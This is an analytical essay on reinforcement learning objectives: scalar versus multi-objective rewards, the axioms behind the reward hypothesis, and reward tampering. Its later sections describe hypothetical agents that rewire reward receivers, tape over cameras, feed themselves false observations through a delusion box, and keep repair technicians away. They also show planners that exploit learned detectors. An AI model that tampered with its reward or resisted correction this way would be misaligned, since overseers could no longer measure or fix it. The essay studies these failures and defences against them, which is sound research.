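The choice of summary can change what the agent prefers. Without discounting, rewards of 4, 4 and 4 score higher than rewards of 0, 0 and 10 on the sum and the minimum, but lower on the maximum. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted minimum of 4, 4 and 4 is 3.24, and it keeps falling as the run gets longer, so an agent that receives only positive rewards would do better to stop early. A harm of −20 counts as only about −7 if it happens ten steps later, so the agent can improve its discounted minimum by postponing the harm.

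A maximum also gives different results depending on whether it is taken before or after averaging. Suppose an agent tests two compounds, and each independently has a 50% chance of scoring 10 and a 50% chance of scoring 0. The expected score of the better compound is 7.5, but the higher of the two expected scores is 5. Tang and colleagues point out that an early method for maximising the best reward, published in 2006, confused these two calculations. With a maximum, the best action can also depend on past results. An agent that has found nothing useful should choose a compound certain to score 7 over one with a 10% chance of scoring 10. If it already has a compound that scores 8, it should choose the second option, because a 7 would not improve its best score.

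A designer could choose a different summary for each measured quantity in the objective. For the delivery robot, the summaries might be the day's total parcels, lowest battery level and hardest impact. A combining rule would still have to turn those three numbers into a ranking.

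## Whether a single scalar reward can express the same goals

An agent can often rank its plans using one score per plan, even when its objective combines several quantities through a minimum rule, a priority order or a limit. Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether a designer can always express that score as a scalar reward.

### The argument over "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. They argued that one number suffices because it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They also regarded scalar reward as the general case, and argued that a general method covers special cases such as several objectives, while methods built for those cases usually don't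 carry over to other problems.

*Scalar reward is not enough* rejects both reasons. A weighted sum can never select some of the options on a Pareto front, such as the shared meal route to two villages, and no scalar can represent a strict priority order. Methods that handle lists of rewards are also more general than scalar methods, because a scalar is a list with one entry.

The point about weighted sums is correct but addresses only part of the claim. A risk-averse utility isn't a weighted sum, and a designer can apply a nonlinear rule to the measured quantities and send the agent the result. The dispute about generality seems less important. A list of quantities holds more information than one number, but an agent can't act on it without a rule for combining them. If that rule gives every run a score and the agent maximises the average score, the agent is maximising a scalar.

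Another argument against scalar reward is that an agent that receives a list of quantities can learn about goals it doesn't have yet, and so adapt quickly when its goal changes. This is a real advantage for learning, but it doesn't show that a scalar can't represent the same goals. Critics also point out that animals trade food against water at rates that change with hunger and thirst. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) criticizes scalar reward but concedes that having several drives doesn't rule it out. The state can include how hungry the animal is, and the reward for food can depend on the state.

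### A scalar reward with memory

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* replaces the yes-or-no question with a list of conditions. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. The first four conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which Harsanyi's theorem also assumes. Stated precisely, for any lotteries A, B and C:

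- **Completeness.** The designer prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when a p chance of A and a 1 − p chance of C is at least as good as a p chance of B and a 1 − p chance of C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
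- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Given a utility function u that fits such preferences, it takes one more line to get a scalar reward. After history h, the reward for a step t is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history, because the intermediate utilities cancel. An agent that maximises the expected total therefore follows the designer's preferences exactly.

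Suppose the meal robot's owner scores a run by the smaller of the two villages' total meals. Serving East on the first day brings the totals to (10, 0). The score is still 0, so the reward is 0. If the robot serves West on the second day, the totals become (10, 10) and the reward is 10. If it serves East again, the reward is 0. A single number at each step represents the minimum rule here, although no weighted sum of the day's deliveries could.

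However, the reward for serving West depends on what the robot did the day before. In general, computing such a reward requires remembering the whole history, which may be more than an agent or its designer can manage. With only two possible steps a day, there are over a billion different 30-day histories. The meal robot is an easy case because two running totals contain all the history needed to compute the reward. If the state includes those totals, the reward depends only on the latest step.

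### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires a further condition called temporal γ-indifference. If t·A means step t followed by A, the condition amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same step t to the start of two futures must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on the step. When the factor is 1, this means that if a fair coin will decide between two futures and one of them must start with an extra step t, the designer shouldn't mind which one does.

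The rest of the derivation is short. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A)

The utility of the step on its own is the reward, and γ(t) is the discount factor. Applying the same equation to A, and then to what remains of A, produces the usual discounted sum. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that preferences fit a Markov reward in this way exactly when all five axioms hold. The theorem has also been written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

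The preferences determine the discount factor, so nobody has to choose it separately. If one delivery is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, the factor for a delivery is 0.9. The factor can differ between steps, and it can be 0 for a step that ends the task.

The meal robot's minimum rule fails the fifth axiom. A day serving East and a day serving West each score 0 on their own, so their difference is 0. If another day serving East comes first, they score 0 and 10, a difference of 10, which no factor can produce from 0. A weighted sum in which each quantity has its own discount factor meets the first four axioms but also fails the fifth. This is why Pitis's solution needed weights that depend on the past.

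Anyone who accepts the first four axioms must also accept a scalar reward of some kind. The remaining disputes are about how much memory the reward needs and whether the axioms are right.

### How a limit on an average breaks two axioms

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* challenges the reward hypothesis with goals that include limits. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a small example to locate the problem. An agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time. Its goal is to maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected value of a second reward at zero or above. Any lottery that meets this limit is better than any that doesn't.

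| History | Main reward | Limited reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

For independence, let A be an equal chance of RL and RR, and let B be LL for certain.

1. A averages 0.5 on the main reward and 0 on the limited one, so it meets the limit.
2. B scores 1 and −1, so it breaks the limit. A is therefore better than B.
3. Now mix each of them equally with RR. A's mixture averages 0.25 and 0.5.
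4. B's mixture averages 0.5 and 0. It now meets the limit, and its main reward is higher, so it is better than A's mixture.

The same addition to both options has reversed the preference, which independence forbids.

For continuity, keep A and compare it with an equal chance of LR and RR, which averages 0 on both rewards. This meets the limit but is worse than A. LR for certain breaks the limit and is worse than either. Continuity requires some mixture of A and LR to be exactly as good as the middle option. But any chance of LR, however small, pulls the limited reward below zero and makes the mixture worse than the middle option. With no chance of LR, the mixture is just A, which is better. There is no break-even point. (The published version uses RR as the worst option here, but its own table shows that RR meets the limit. The argument works with LR.)

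A preference reversal that violates independence would look strange in practice. Suppose the delivery company allows an average of 0.1 near-misses an hour and otherwise wants as many parcels delivered as possible. It prefers the careful plan, with 9 parcels and 0.05 near-misses, to the fast plan, with 12 and 0.3. Then a forecast gives an 80% chance of snow that would keep the robot in the depot. The fast plan now averages 2.4 parcels and 0.06 near-misses, and the careful plan averages 1.8 and 0.01. Both meet the limit, so the company should switch to the fast plan, even though the streets would be no safer than before if the robot did go out.

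A manager who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the limit rather than the axiom. The company could instead subtract a large penalty from the score of any month with more than a set number of near-misses. This rule scores what actually happens, so it satisfies the first four axioms, and a scalar reward that uses a running count of near-misses can represent it. A company with ten thousand robots might care about the average, because across a fleet that large the average makes the total nearly certain. Even then, it would be natural to score the history of the whole fleet, and each robot's reward would depend on what the others had done.

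### Values that nobody can compare

The completeness axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question this requirement using an argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang. She argues that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. The same might be true of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and breakfast. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't want to abandon scalar rewards, but they want designers to know what they give up by using them.

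Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them, and slightly improving one option can show which is the case. Suppose a committee can't choose between building a new train line and keeping the view it would spoil. If the members were indifferent, making the line slightly cheaper would lead them to choose it, so if they still can't choose, they have no ranking of the two options.

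A reasonable designer might reject completeness. For example, the delivery company might be confident only that one near-miss offsets between 5 and 20 delivered parcels. The fast plan is better at 5 and the careful plan is better at 20, so the company has no preference between them. It still prefers either plan to one that delivers less, uses more energy and causes more near-misses. This goal corresponds to a set of scalar rewards, and the agent can rank two plans only when all of those rewards put them in the same order. For other pairs it needs another rule, such as asking a person.

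Hamidi and Deacon argue that biological goals also violate completeness, because evolution fills different niches with organisms that nobody can rank, and because survival is a threshold to pass rather than an amount to maximise. The survival argument seems mistaken. A pass-or-fail test ranks every outcome at one of two levels, and a reward of 1 for surviving and 0 for not surviving represents that ranking. The variety of organisms is better evidence that evolution has no goal than that it has a goal no reward can express.

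### Preferences that go round in a circle

Few people would defend circular preferences in a single agent, since it could keep trading A for B, B for C and C for A, and pay a little each time. But a group's majority preferences can be circular even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

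*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes how cyclic preferences affect a reward that a computer learns from pooled human choices. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Under the standard model of choice, each majority corresponds to a score difference of about 0.69, so the three differences should add up to about 2.1. But if each answer has a single score, the differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero. The best the computer can do is give all three answers the same score and predict that people are evenly split on every pair. If its description of the answers is too coarse to tell them apart, the cycle no longer appears, but only because the computer is ignoring real differences between them.

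Replacing the scalar with several measured quantities doesn't resolve the conflict, because any rule that combines them into a ranking will also disagree with one of the three majorities, and somebody has to decide how to settle that disagreement.

### Absolute priorities

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers designers who reject continuity. The paper adds an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. This rules out a break-even point, for the same reason as in the LR example.

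Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if the other three axioms hold, a list of utilities in strict priority order can replace the single utility. With one catastrophic outcome, two numbers per outcome are enough. Each safe outcome gets 0 and its ordinary utility, and the catastrophe gets −1 and 0. The average of the first number is then the negative of the probability of catastrophe, so the agent minimizes that probability first and uses the average of the second number only to break ties.

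*Scalar reward is not enough* is right that a scalar can't represent a strict priority order in general. A scalar may still work in a known environment with a fixed set of plans. For example, if no two plans differ by more than 12 parcels, and their near-miss rates are either equal or at least 0.0001 apart, any penalty above 120,000 parcels per near-miss ranks the plans the same way a strict priority would. But a new pair of plans with closer near-miss rates could require a larger penalty, and no finite penalty works for every environment.

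Giving up continuity does less harm than giving up independence. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with discounting, a strict priority order still has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. When a goal limits an average, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state. A priority order with a threshold on average near-misses, like those in the previous section, violates independence just as a limit does.

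Whether to reject continuity depends on how literally the designer means "absolute". Anyone who drives to a shop accepts a tiny risk of killing someone for a minor benefit. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. For the delivery robot, a very high penalty seems closer to what the company wants, because the robot could still leave the depot.

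### Aversion to risk

In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence implies that this shared part shouldn't affect which option people prefer.

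Abel and colleagues take the example to show that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. That is too broad. An agent can be averse to risk because extra gains matter less and less to it, and this satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Sometimes it even satisfies the fifth. Suppose a total of x is worth 1 − e^(−x). If the first step earns a and the rest of the run earns b, then

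1 − e^(−(a+b)) = (1 − e^(−a)) + e^(−a) (1 − e^(−b))

A scalar Markov reward can express the goal of a risk-averse agent that maximizes the expected value of 1 − e^(−total earnings), as long as earnings are never negative. For a step that earns a, the reward is 1 − e^(−a) and the discount factor is e^(−a). Silver and colleagues are therefore right about this kind of risk aversion. Other risk-averse curves, such as a square root, require the state to include a running total of earnings.

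A goal that penalises variance can require an agent to remember what it has already received. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. Choosing the opposite is best when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent can only do this if it remembers the first number. The paper attributes the problem to the fifth axiom and suggests adding memory to the state.

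Memory lets a reward pick out the best policy in that example, but a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. With a penalty of 4 times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, yet a fair coin toss between 1 and 0 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is worse than a certain 0. The agent would therefore turn down a chance of a gain with no risk of loss. This counts against variance penalties more than against the axiom.

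Fairness provides a better reason to reject independence. Suppose a hospital robot has one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients, Alice and Bob. The hospital is indifferent between giving the dose to Alice and giving it to Bob, but it may prefer tossing a coin to either. Independence doesn't allow this, because it requires a random choice between two equally good options to be exactly as good as each of them.

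One reply is that the history should record how the robot chose. "Bob got the drug after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Bob got the drug", and a scalar reward can give it a higher score. This works for the hospital and is probably the right way to write the objective. But designers could make almost any preference fit a scalar reward by redescribing the outcomes this way. If they can always do so until the axioms hold, the reward hypothesis no longer rules anything out.

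### Which objectives fit

The axioms also sort the objectives from earlier sections.

| Objective | Axiom it breaks | What a scalar reward needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one discount factor | None | Only the latest step |
| Minimum of each step's quantities, added up | None | Only the latest step |
| Minimum of each run's totals | Temporal γ-indifference | Running totals |
| Weighted sum, different discount factors | Temporal γ-indifference | A step count |
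| Strict priority order | Continuity | A large enough penalty, in a fixed environment |
| Minimum of the averages over runs | Independence | Not possible in general |
| Limit on an average | Independence and continuity | Not possible in general |

A scalar reward can't express the minimum of the averages. Under that rule, choosing which village to serve by coin toss scores 5, while serving either village alone scores 0, and no scalar reward can rank the coin toss above both of the routes it mixes. More generally, a scalar reward can match a rule for combining average totals in every environment only if the rule ranks those totals as a weighted sum would.

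### Tasks defined by behaviour

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways a designer might define a task by the behaviour they want: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of fixed-length runs. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but the paper proves that each kind includes some that no Markov reward can express.

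The two-state counterexample can be illustrated with a robot that alternates between two streets and can keep left or right on each. Keeping left on both is acceptable, and so is keeping right on both, but switching sides confuses pedestrians. With a Markov reward, the robot's value is the sum of its rewards on the two streets. For "left, left" to beat "left, right", keeping left on the second street must bring more reward than keeping right. For "right, right" to beat "right, left", the reverse must hold, so no Markov reward can satisfy both conditions.

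In this case the goal fails the fifth axiom. Including in the state which side the robot used last fixes this, because the reward can then penalise switching.

In another of their examples, which cannot be repaired this way, the designer accepts a policy only if it would take a certain action in a state that it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so no reward based on what happens can distinguish them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes such goals by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. Not everyone would accept this assumption, since a company may care whether its robot would stop if someone pressed the emergency button, even if nobody ever does. In practice, the company would have to press the button sometimes during training and reward the robot for stopping.

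Shuwa Miura showed in 2022 that vector Markov rewards are strictly more expressive than scalar ones, a result that both *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and Hamidi and Deacon cite. The two-street example shows how using a list of rewards can help. One quantity is +1 for keeping left on the first street and −1 for keeping left on the second, and another is its negative. Each trip along both streets gives (0, 0) if the robot stays on one side, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) if it switches. Requiring both averages to be at least −0.5 accepts exactly the two good policies, without any memory.

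This works only if the robot doesn't randomise. A robot that tosses a coin on every street also averages (0, 0), but it switches sides half the time. The extra expressiveness comes from judging averages against requirements, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that gaining it always means giving up at least one of the axioms.

### Expressiveness and ease of use

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences and preferences to their meanings. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, because doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Their table of goal languages lists priorities, limits, sensitivity to risk and average reward as more expressive than Markov reward. However, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* allows a discount factor of 1 and so counts average reward as a form of Markov reward. The ranking therefore depends on how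 Markov reward is defined.

The answer also depends on the standard of comparison. Researchers who compared seventeen ways of specifying objectives counted one as able to express another only if it could do so in every environment. This standard suits a general theory but is stricter than a company with one robot in one city needs. Very expressive options, such as an arbitrary score for every possible run, are generally impractical to optimise.

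Markov rewards remain popular largely because they are easy to compute with. A computer can work backwards from later states and reuse each result. Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that either construct a suitable Markov reward for a task or show that none exists, provided the environment is finite and the task is one of their three kinds.

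## Objectives the agent computes itself and rewards it receives from outside

The delivery company's score ranks the robot's plans in the same order whether the depot computer or the robot calculates it. But the two designs can produce different behaviour once the robot can interfere with the measurements or with the equipment that turns them into a score.

### Three delivery robots

Suppose the company builds three robots that share its hourly formula for parcels, energy and near-misses.

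- The reward robot maximises a number that the depot sends to its radio receiver. The depot calculates the number from the robot's parcel scanner, energy meter and near-miss camera.
- The sensor robot has no use for the receiver. It applies the formula to the readings of the same three instruments and maximises the result.
- The model robot uses the instruments to maintain a model of the streets. It applies the formula to what the model represents as happening there.

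All three plan well and know how their own hardware works. Each could put tape over the camera or rewire the receiver so that it reports 100 points every hour.

| Plan, per hour | Reward robot | Sensor robot | Model robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast plan | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast plan, camera covered | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Stay in the depot, receiver rewired | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The reward robot rewires its receiver and stays at home. If engineers sealed the receiver, the robot would cover its camera instead. The sensor robot would gain nothing by rewiring the receiver, but it still covers its camera, because the fast plan scores 9 when no near-misses appear in the readings. It would score even higher by scanning the same parcel a thousand times. The model robot keeps to the careful plan because its model predicts that pedestrians will still be in the street after the camera is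 taped over.

That prediction has to be right. If the model includes pedestrians only while the camera can see them, it predicts an empty street when the camera is covered, and the model robot also scores the fast plan at 9.

A faulty measurement can mislead an agent that never plans to tamper with anything. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent may come to prefer situations where a sensor error gives it the maximum reward. If low sun blinds a robot's camera on one street every afternoon, and the error produces the maximum reward, the robot will learn by trial and error to go to that street. Standard learning methods handle such errors badly, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

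### Rewards, histories and unknown utilities

Daniel Dewey distinguished three kinds of agent in 2011, and simplified formulas show how they differ. Let h be a possible history, meaning everything the agent does and observes over its run, and let P(h | a) be the probability of that history if the agent now takes action a. A reward maximiser picks the action with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | a) Σₜ rₜ(h)

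where rₜ(h) is the reward it receives at step t of that history. An observation-utility maximiser uses a function U that its designer has chosen:

Σₕ P(h | a) U(h)

A value learner doesn't know the right U. It has a probability for each candidate and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives:

Σₕ P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

The sensor robot is an observation-utility maximiser with a poorly chosen U. Since a history includes the robot's actions as well as its readings, a better U could subtract points when the robot reaches for the tape. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) show in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if a policy without random choices can do the task reliably, some function of the history avoids the camera problem. This function rewards the agent only for following that policy.

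They admit this has little practical use, because a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. A useful function has to recognise a finished job however the robot went about it. That is hard to write when the robot can influence the readings the function uses.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would tamper with their own observations if given an easy way to do it. In their setup, a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with any other.

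A reward maximiser would use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent believes with probability p that the box exists, and it expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box has an expected reward of at least p, because the box can deliver a constant reward of 1. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes a constant reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better when p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure it exists, and exploring can make it that sure.

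A goal-seeking agent, which gets 1 point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, uses the box at a much lower p. Ring and Orseau halve the value of the goal for every step of delay. If the agent could fake the observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to actually reach the goal, it uses the box once p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. An agent that tries to predict its next observation also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence it can always predict correctly. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use, because it learns very little about the world from observations it has written itself.

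The goal-seeker and the predictor end up more helpless than the reward maximiser because they have to replace their observations, and so can no longer see their environment. The reward maximiser can overwrite the reward and leave every other observation intact.

Ring and Orseau next let the environment alter the agent's code. They found that, under some simplifying conditions, an optimal reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive with its code unchanged. By this argument, a delivery robot that sits in the depot awarding itself 100 points an hour would have a reason to keep away the technician who comes to repair it.

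Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs, and their agents are ideal planners with unlimited computing power. The results are good evidence about which behaviour an objective favours, but much weaker evidence about what a particular trained system will do.

### Judging the future by the current formula

A robot can corrupt its score by changing the formula, such as by editing the file that holds the near-miss weight, or by changing the formula's inputs, such as by putting tape on the camera. Everitt and colleagues call the first reward function tampering and the second input tampering.

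They trace one defence against editing to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. At step k, the agent scores the whole predicted future with the function it has at step k, even if it expects to have a different one later. If θₖ stands for the weights at step k, the agent maximises

Σₜ R(sₜ; θₖ) instead of Σₜ R(sₜ; θₜ)

Suppose the delivery robot could change its near-miss weight from −20 to 0, which would make it switch from the careful plan to the fast one. By the new formula, the edit looks attractive, because the fast plan would score 9 points an hour and the careful plan now scores 6. By the current formula, the fast plan scores only 3, so the robot would lose 3 points an hour by switching. The robot judges the edit by its current formula, so it leaves the weight at −20.

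Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid world. The agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the mistake, and standing on two other squares flips the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function has no such reason to rewrite it, although some versions avoid the user to keep their current reward weights.

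The defence assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people could inspect a robot's weights, for instance, the robot might gain by changing them to look more cooperative.

It also doesn't prevent the camera from being covered. The sensor robot already scores every plan with its current formula, which gives 9 points to the fast plan with a covered camera.

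### Utility over a modelled world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes the approach that the model robot uses. Hibbard explains it with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about how they are, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them. A film on television also shows him things that aren't happening, but he knows they are make-believe, so his view of the dogs does not change.

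The agent works in two steps. It first finds the model m that best explains its history h of actions and observations. It then averages utility over the hidden states z that the model considers possible:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, m) u(h, z)

Hibbard's first example is a world with three switches that move through a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them goes the wrong way. The agent can see two of the switches and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. It also has a delusion box that can overwrite what it sees. Using the box would affect the score only by changing how well the agent guesses. Without seeing the real switches, it would guess less well, because the chance that the pattern has run undisturbed falls to about 61% after 50 steps. The agent's model predicts this decline, so the agent does not use the box.

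The agent has an incentive to keep observing because of the 1% unpredictability in its environment. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. It would have no reason to value its senses, but also no reason to deceive itself.

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard includes descriptions in the function for the agent to match against the model later. For example, a function might give 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and include photographs and an address to identify him. The agent fails or has to keep searching if nothing in the model matches, and it will look after the wrong thing if the wrong thing matches. Hibbard gives two worked examples but doesn't prove that the method works for a broad class of agents.

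Everitt and colleagues add two conditions, both of which seem demanding for a large neural network. The utility function must correctly interpret the model's internal encoding, which can change. A model might encode 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function still based on the old encoding would reward the opposite behaviour.

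The other condition is that observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. A model that learns by predicting observations is not trained to track anything that never affects them. If near-misses show up only on the camera, a robot whose camera is covered may stop tracking them. If a second camera at the street corner or complaints from pedestrians also revealed near-misses, tracking them would help the model predict its observations.

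In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers worries about bad models by arguing that they cause simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is fair for gross errors, which a company would discover early, but less reassuring about a model accurate enough to deliver parcels and wrong only about people the camera can't see.

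An accurate model doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its reward sensor, because the sensor is also part of the world that its utility function can refer to. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) construct a utility function over states of the world that gives its highest value to states in which the sensor always reports the maximum. An agent with this function and a perfect model would rewire the sensor and know exactly what it had done. The model robot avoids this only because its formula refers to pedestrians and parcels. Everitt and Hutter draw a comparison with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers perfectly pleasant delusions, which a reward maximiser would plug itself into but an agent with a suitable utility function over the real world would not.

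### Learning the utility function from evidence

Dewey's value learner is an attractive alternative because few designers could write down a utility function for something like making people happy. *Value learners & wireheading* introduces it with the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer, either at home or at work. The drone scores each possible future using the beliefs about utility it would hold in that future. It therefore has a reason to ask the customer which address is right if the reply would settle the question.

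The same rule can reward an agent for influencing its own evidence. Everitt and Hutter give a chess example with two candidate utility functions. Losing has a utility of −1 under ordinary chess and +1 under reverse chess, while a neutral position has a utility of 0 under both. The agent correctly thinks ordinary chess is more likely, with a probability of two-thirds.

If the agent loses on purpose and leaves its sensor alone, its expected value is −1 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = −1/3, so it would do better to stay neutral. But if it also tampers with the sensor to make it report +1, only reverse chess fits the evidence. The agent can foresee that it will become certain of reverse chess and will have scored 1 by that standard. Everitt and Hutter prove that a value learner that takes its reward readings at face value in this way ranks actions exactly as a plain reward maximiser does.

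Their remedy compares the agent's prediction of what the sensor will report after an action with its prediction of what the sensor should report, given its beliefs about utility. After the rigged loss, the agent is certain of a reading of +1, but based on its beliefs about chess, it assigns only a one-third probability that a loss deserves +1. The remedy forbids any action for which the two predictions differ, so nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering.

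In a toy experiment with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions, a reward maximiser always went to a state that fixed its sensor at the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could only take actions that led to states with a working sensor. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the designer to supply two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the sensor is working.

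An agent can also treat everything people tell it as evidence about what they want, and refuse to learn from sources it has corrupted. Everitt and colleagues find that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only reason to influence its evidence is to make it more informative. That is mostly welcome, but they note that it could include interrogating the user by force. The agent also never observes people's wishes directly, so the designer must specify how their words and actions relate to those wishes, and the agent can't check whether the designer is right.

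### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, described an agent much like the model robot in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A world model predicts how the situation would develop under a sequence of actions. A cost module gives every predicted state s a number, and lower numbers are better:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Each IC is an intrinsic cost, which the designers set and learning cannot change. Each TC is a trainable cost. The u's and v's are weights that another part of the agent can adjust to suit the task. Before acting, the agent searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost. It carries out the first part of that sequence, observes what happens and plans again.

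The trainable costs predict intrinsic costs that would arise after the end of the agent's current plan. The agent stores past states with the intrinsic costs that followed, and trains a network to predict those costs from the states. For example, a delivery robot might have an intrinsic cost for an empty battery. After the battery had run out a few times, a trainable cost would rise as soon as the robot headed away from its charger with little power left, even if the battery would last well beyond the end of the current plan.

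LeCun suggests that the fixed part include terms for physical damage, low energy and obvious dangers, and a drive to see joy in nearby people. In later talks he added guardrails, which are fixed penalties that apply whatever task the user sets. A household robot might have one for moving fast near people while it holds a knife. LeCun argues that the agent can't ignore a guardrail the way a language model can ignore an instruction, because it produces its actions by minimising the total. But in a weighted sum, a large enough task term can still outweigh a guardrail unless the planner treats the guardrail as a hard limit.

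This design removes the reward receiver, and with a good world model, the agent also gains nothing by covering the camera. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that the design leaves the hardest part unspecified. Engineers can connect a cost to a battery gauge or a force sensor, but no instrument measures human welfare, so a cost based on it would need a learned detector. A planner that searches for low costs will also find the cases that the detector gets wrong.

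Testing might miss the problem. Suppose a detector mistakes one harmful plan in 10,000 for a harmless one. It would be right 99.99% of the time in a test on randomly chosen harmful plans, but a planner that considers a million harmful plans will come across about 100 that the detector accepts. If any of them finishes the task more efficiently than the honest plans, the planner will choose it.

LeCun generally replies to such worries that engineers will refine objectives and guardrails by trial and error, as they made jet engines reliable without first proving them safe. This seems right for a robot whose failures are visible and limited, but less convincing for an agent that can foresee being corrected and has a reason to avoid it.

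A designer could also penalize situations unlike those the detector learned from. This would rule out many of the 100 bad plans, along with some good ideas that nobody has tried. Byrnes accepts that continued learning is a partial remedy, because strange situations become familiar once the agent has been in them. It does not help with actions that nobody can undo or situations that the agent deliberately avoids.

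People are some evidence that the problem can be solved, since most of them care about others and would not trade their friends for a convincing illusion. Byrnes thinks that understanding the innate drives behind human social behaviour would probably help, but does not present this as a finished plan.

### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton keep the reward external but change its source. They argue that much current training relies on prejudgement. For example, an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, so the assistant can never learn that an idea the expert dislikes would have worked. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences, such as a cake's rating from someone who has eaten it rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe.

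A neural network could combine several measurements into one reward suited to each user's goal. For someone learning Spanish, for example, it could use exam results. Users' feedback would then adjust the network to "identify and correct any misalignment". Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

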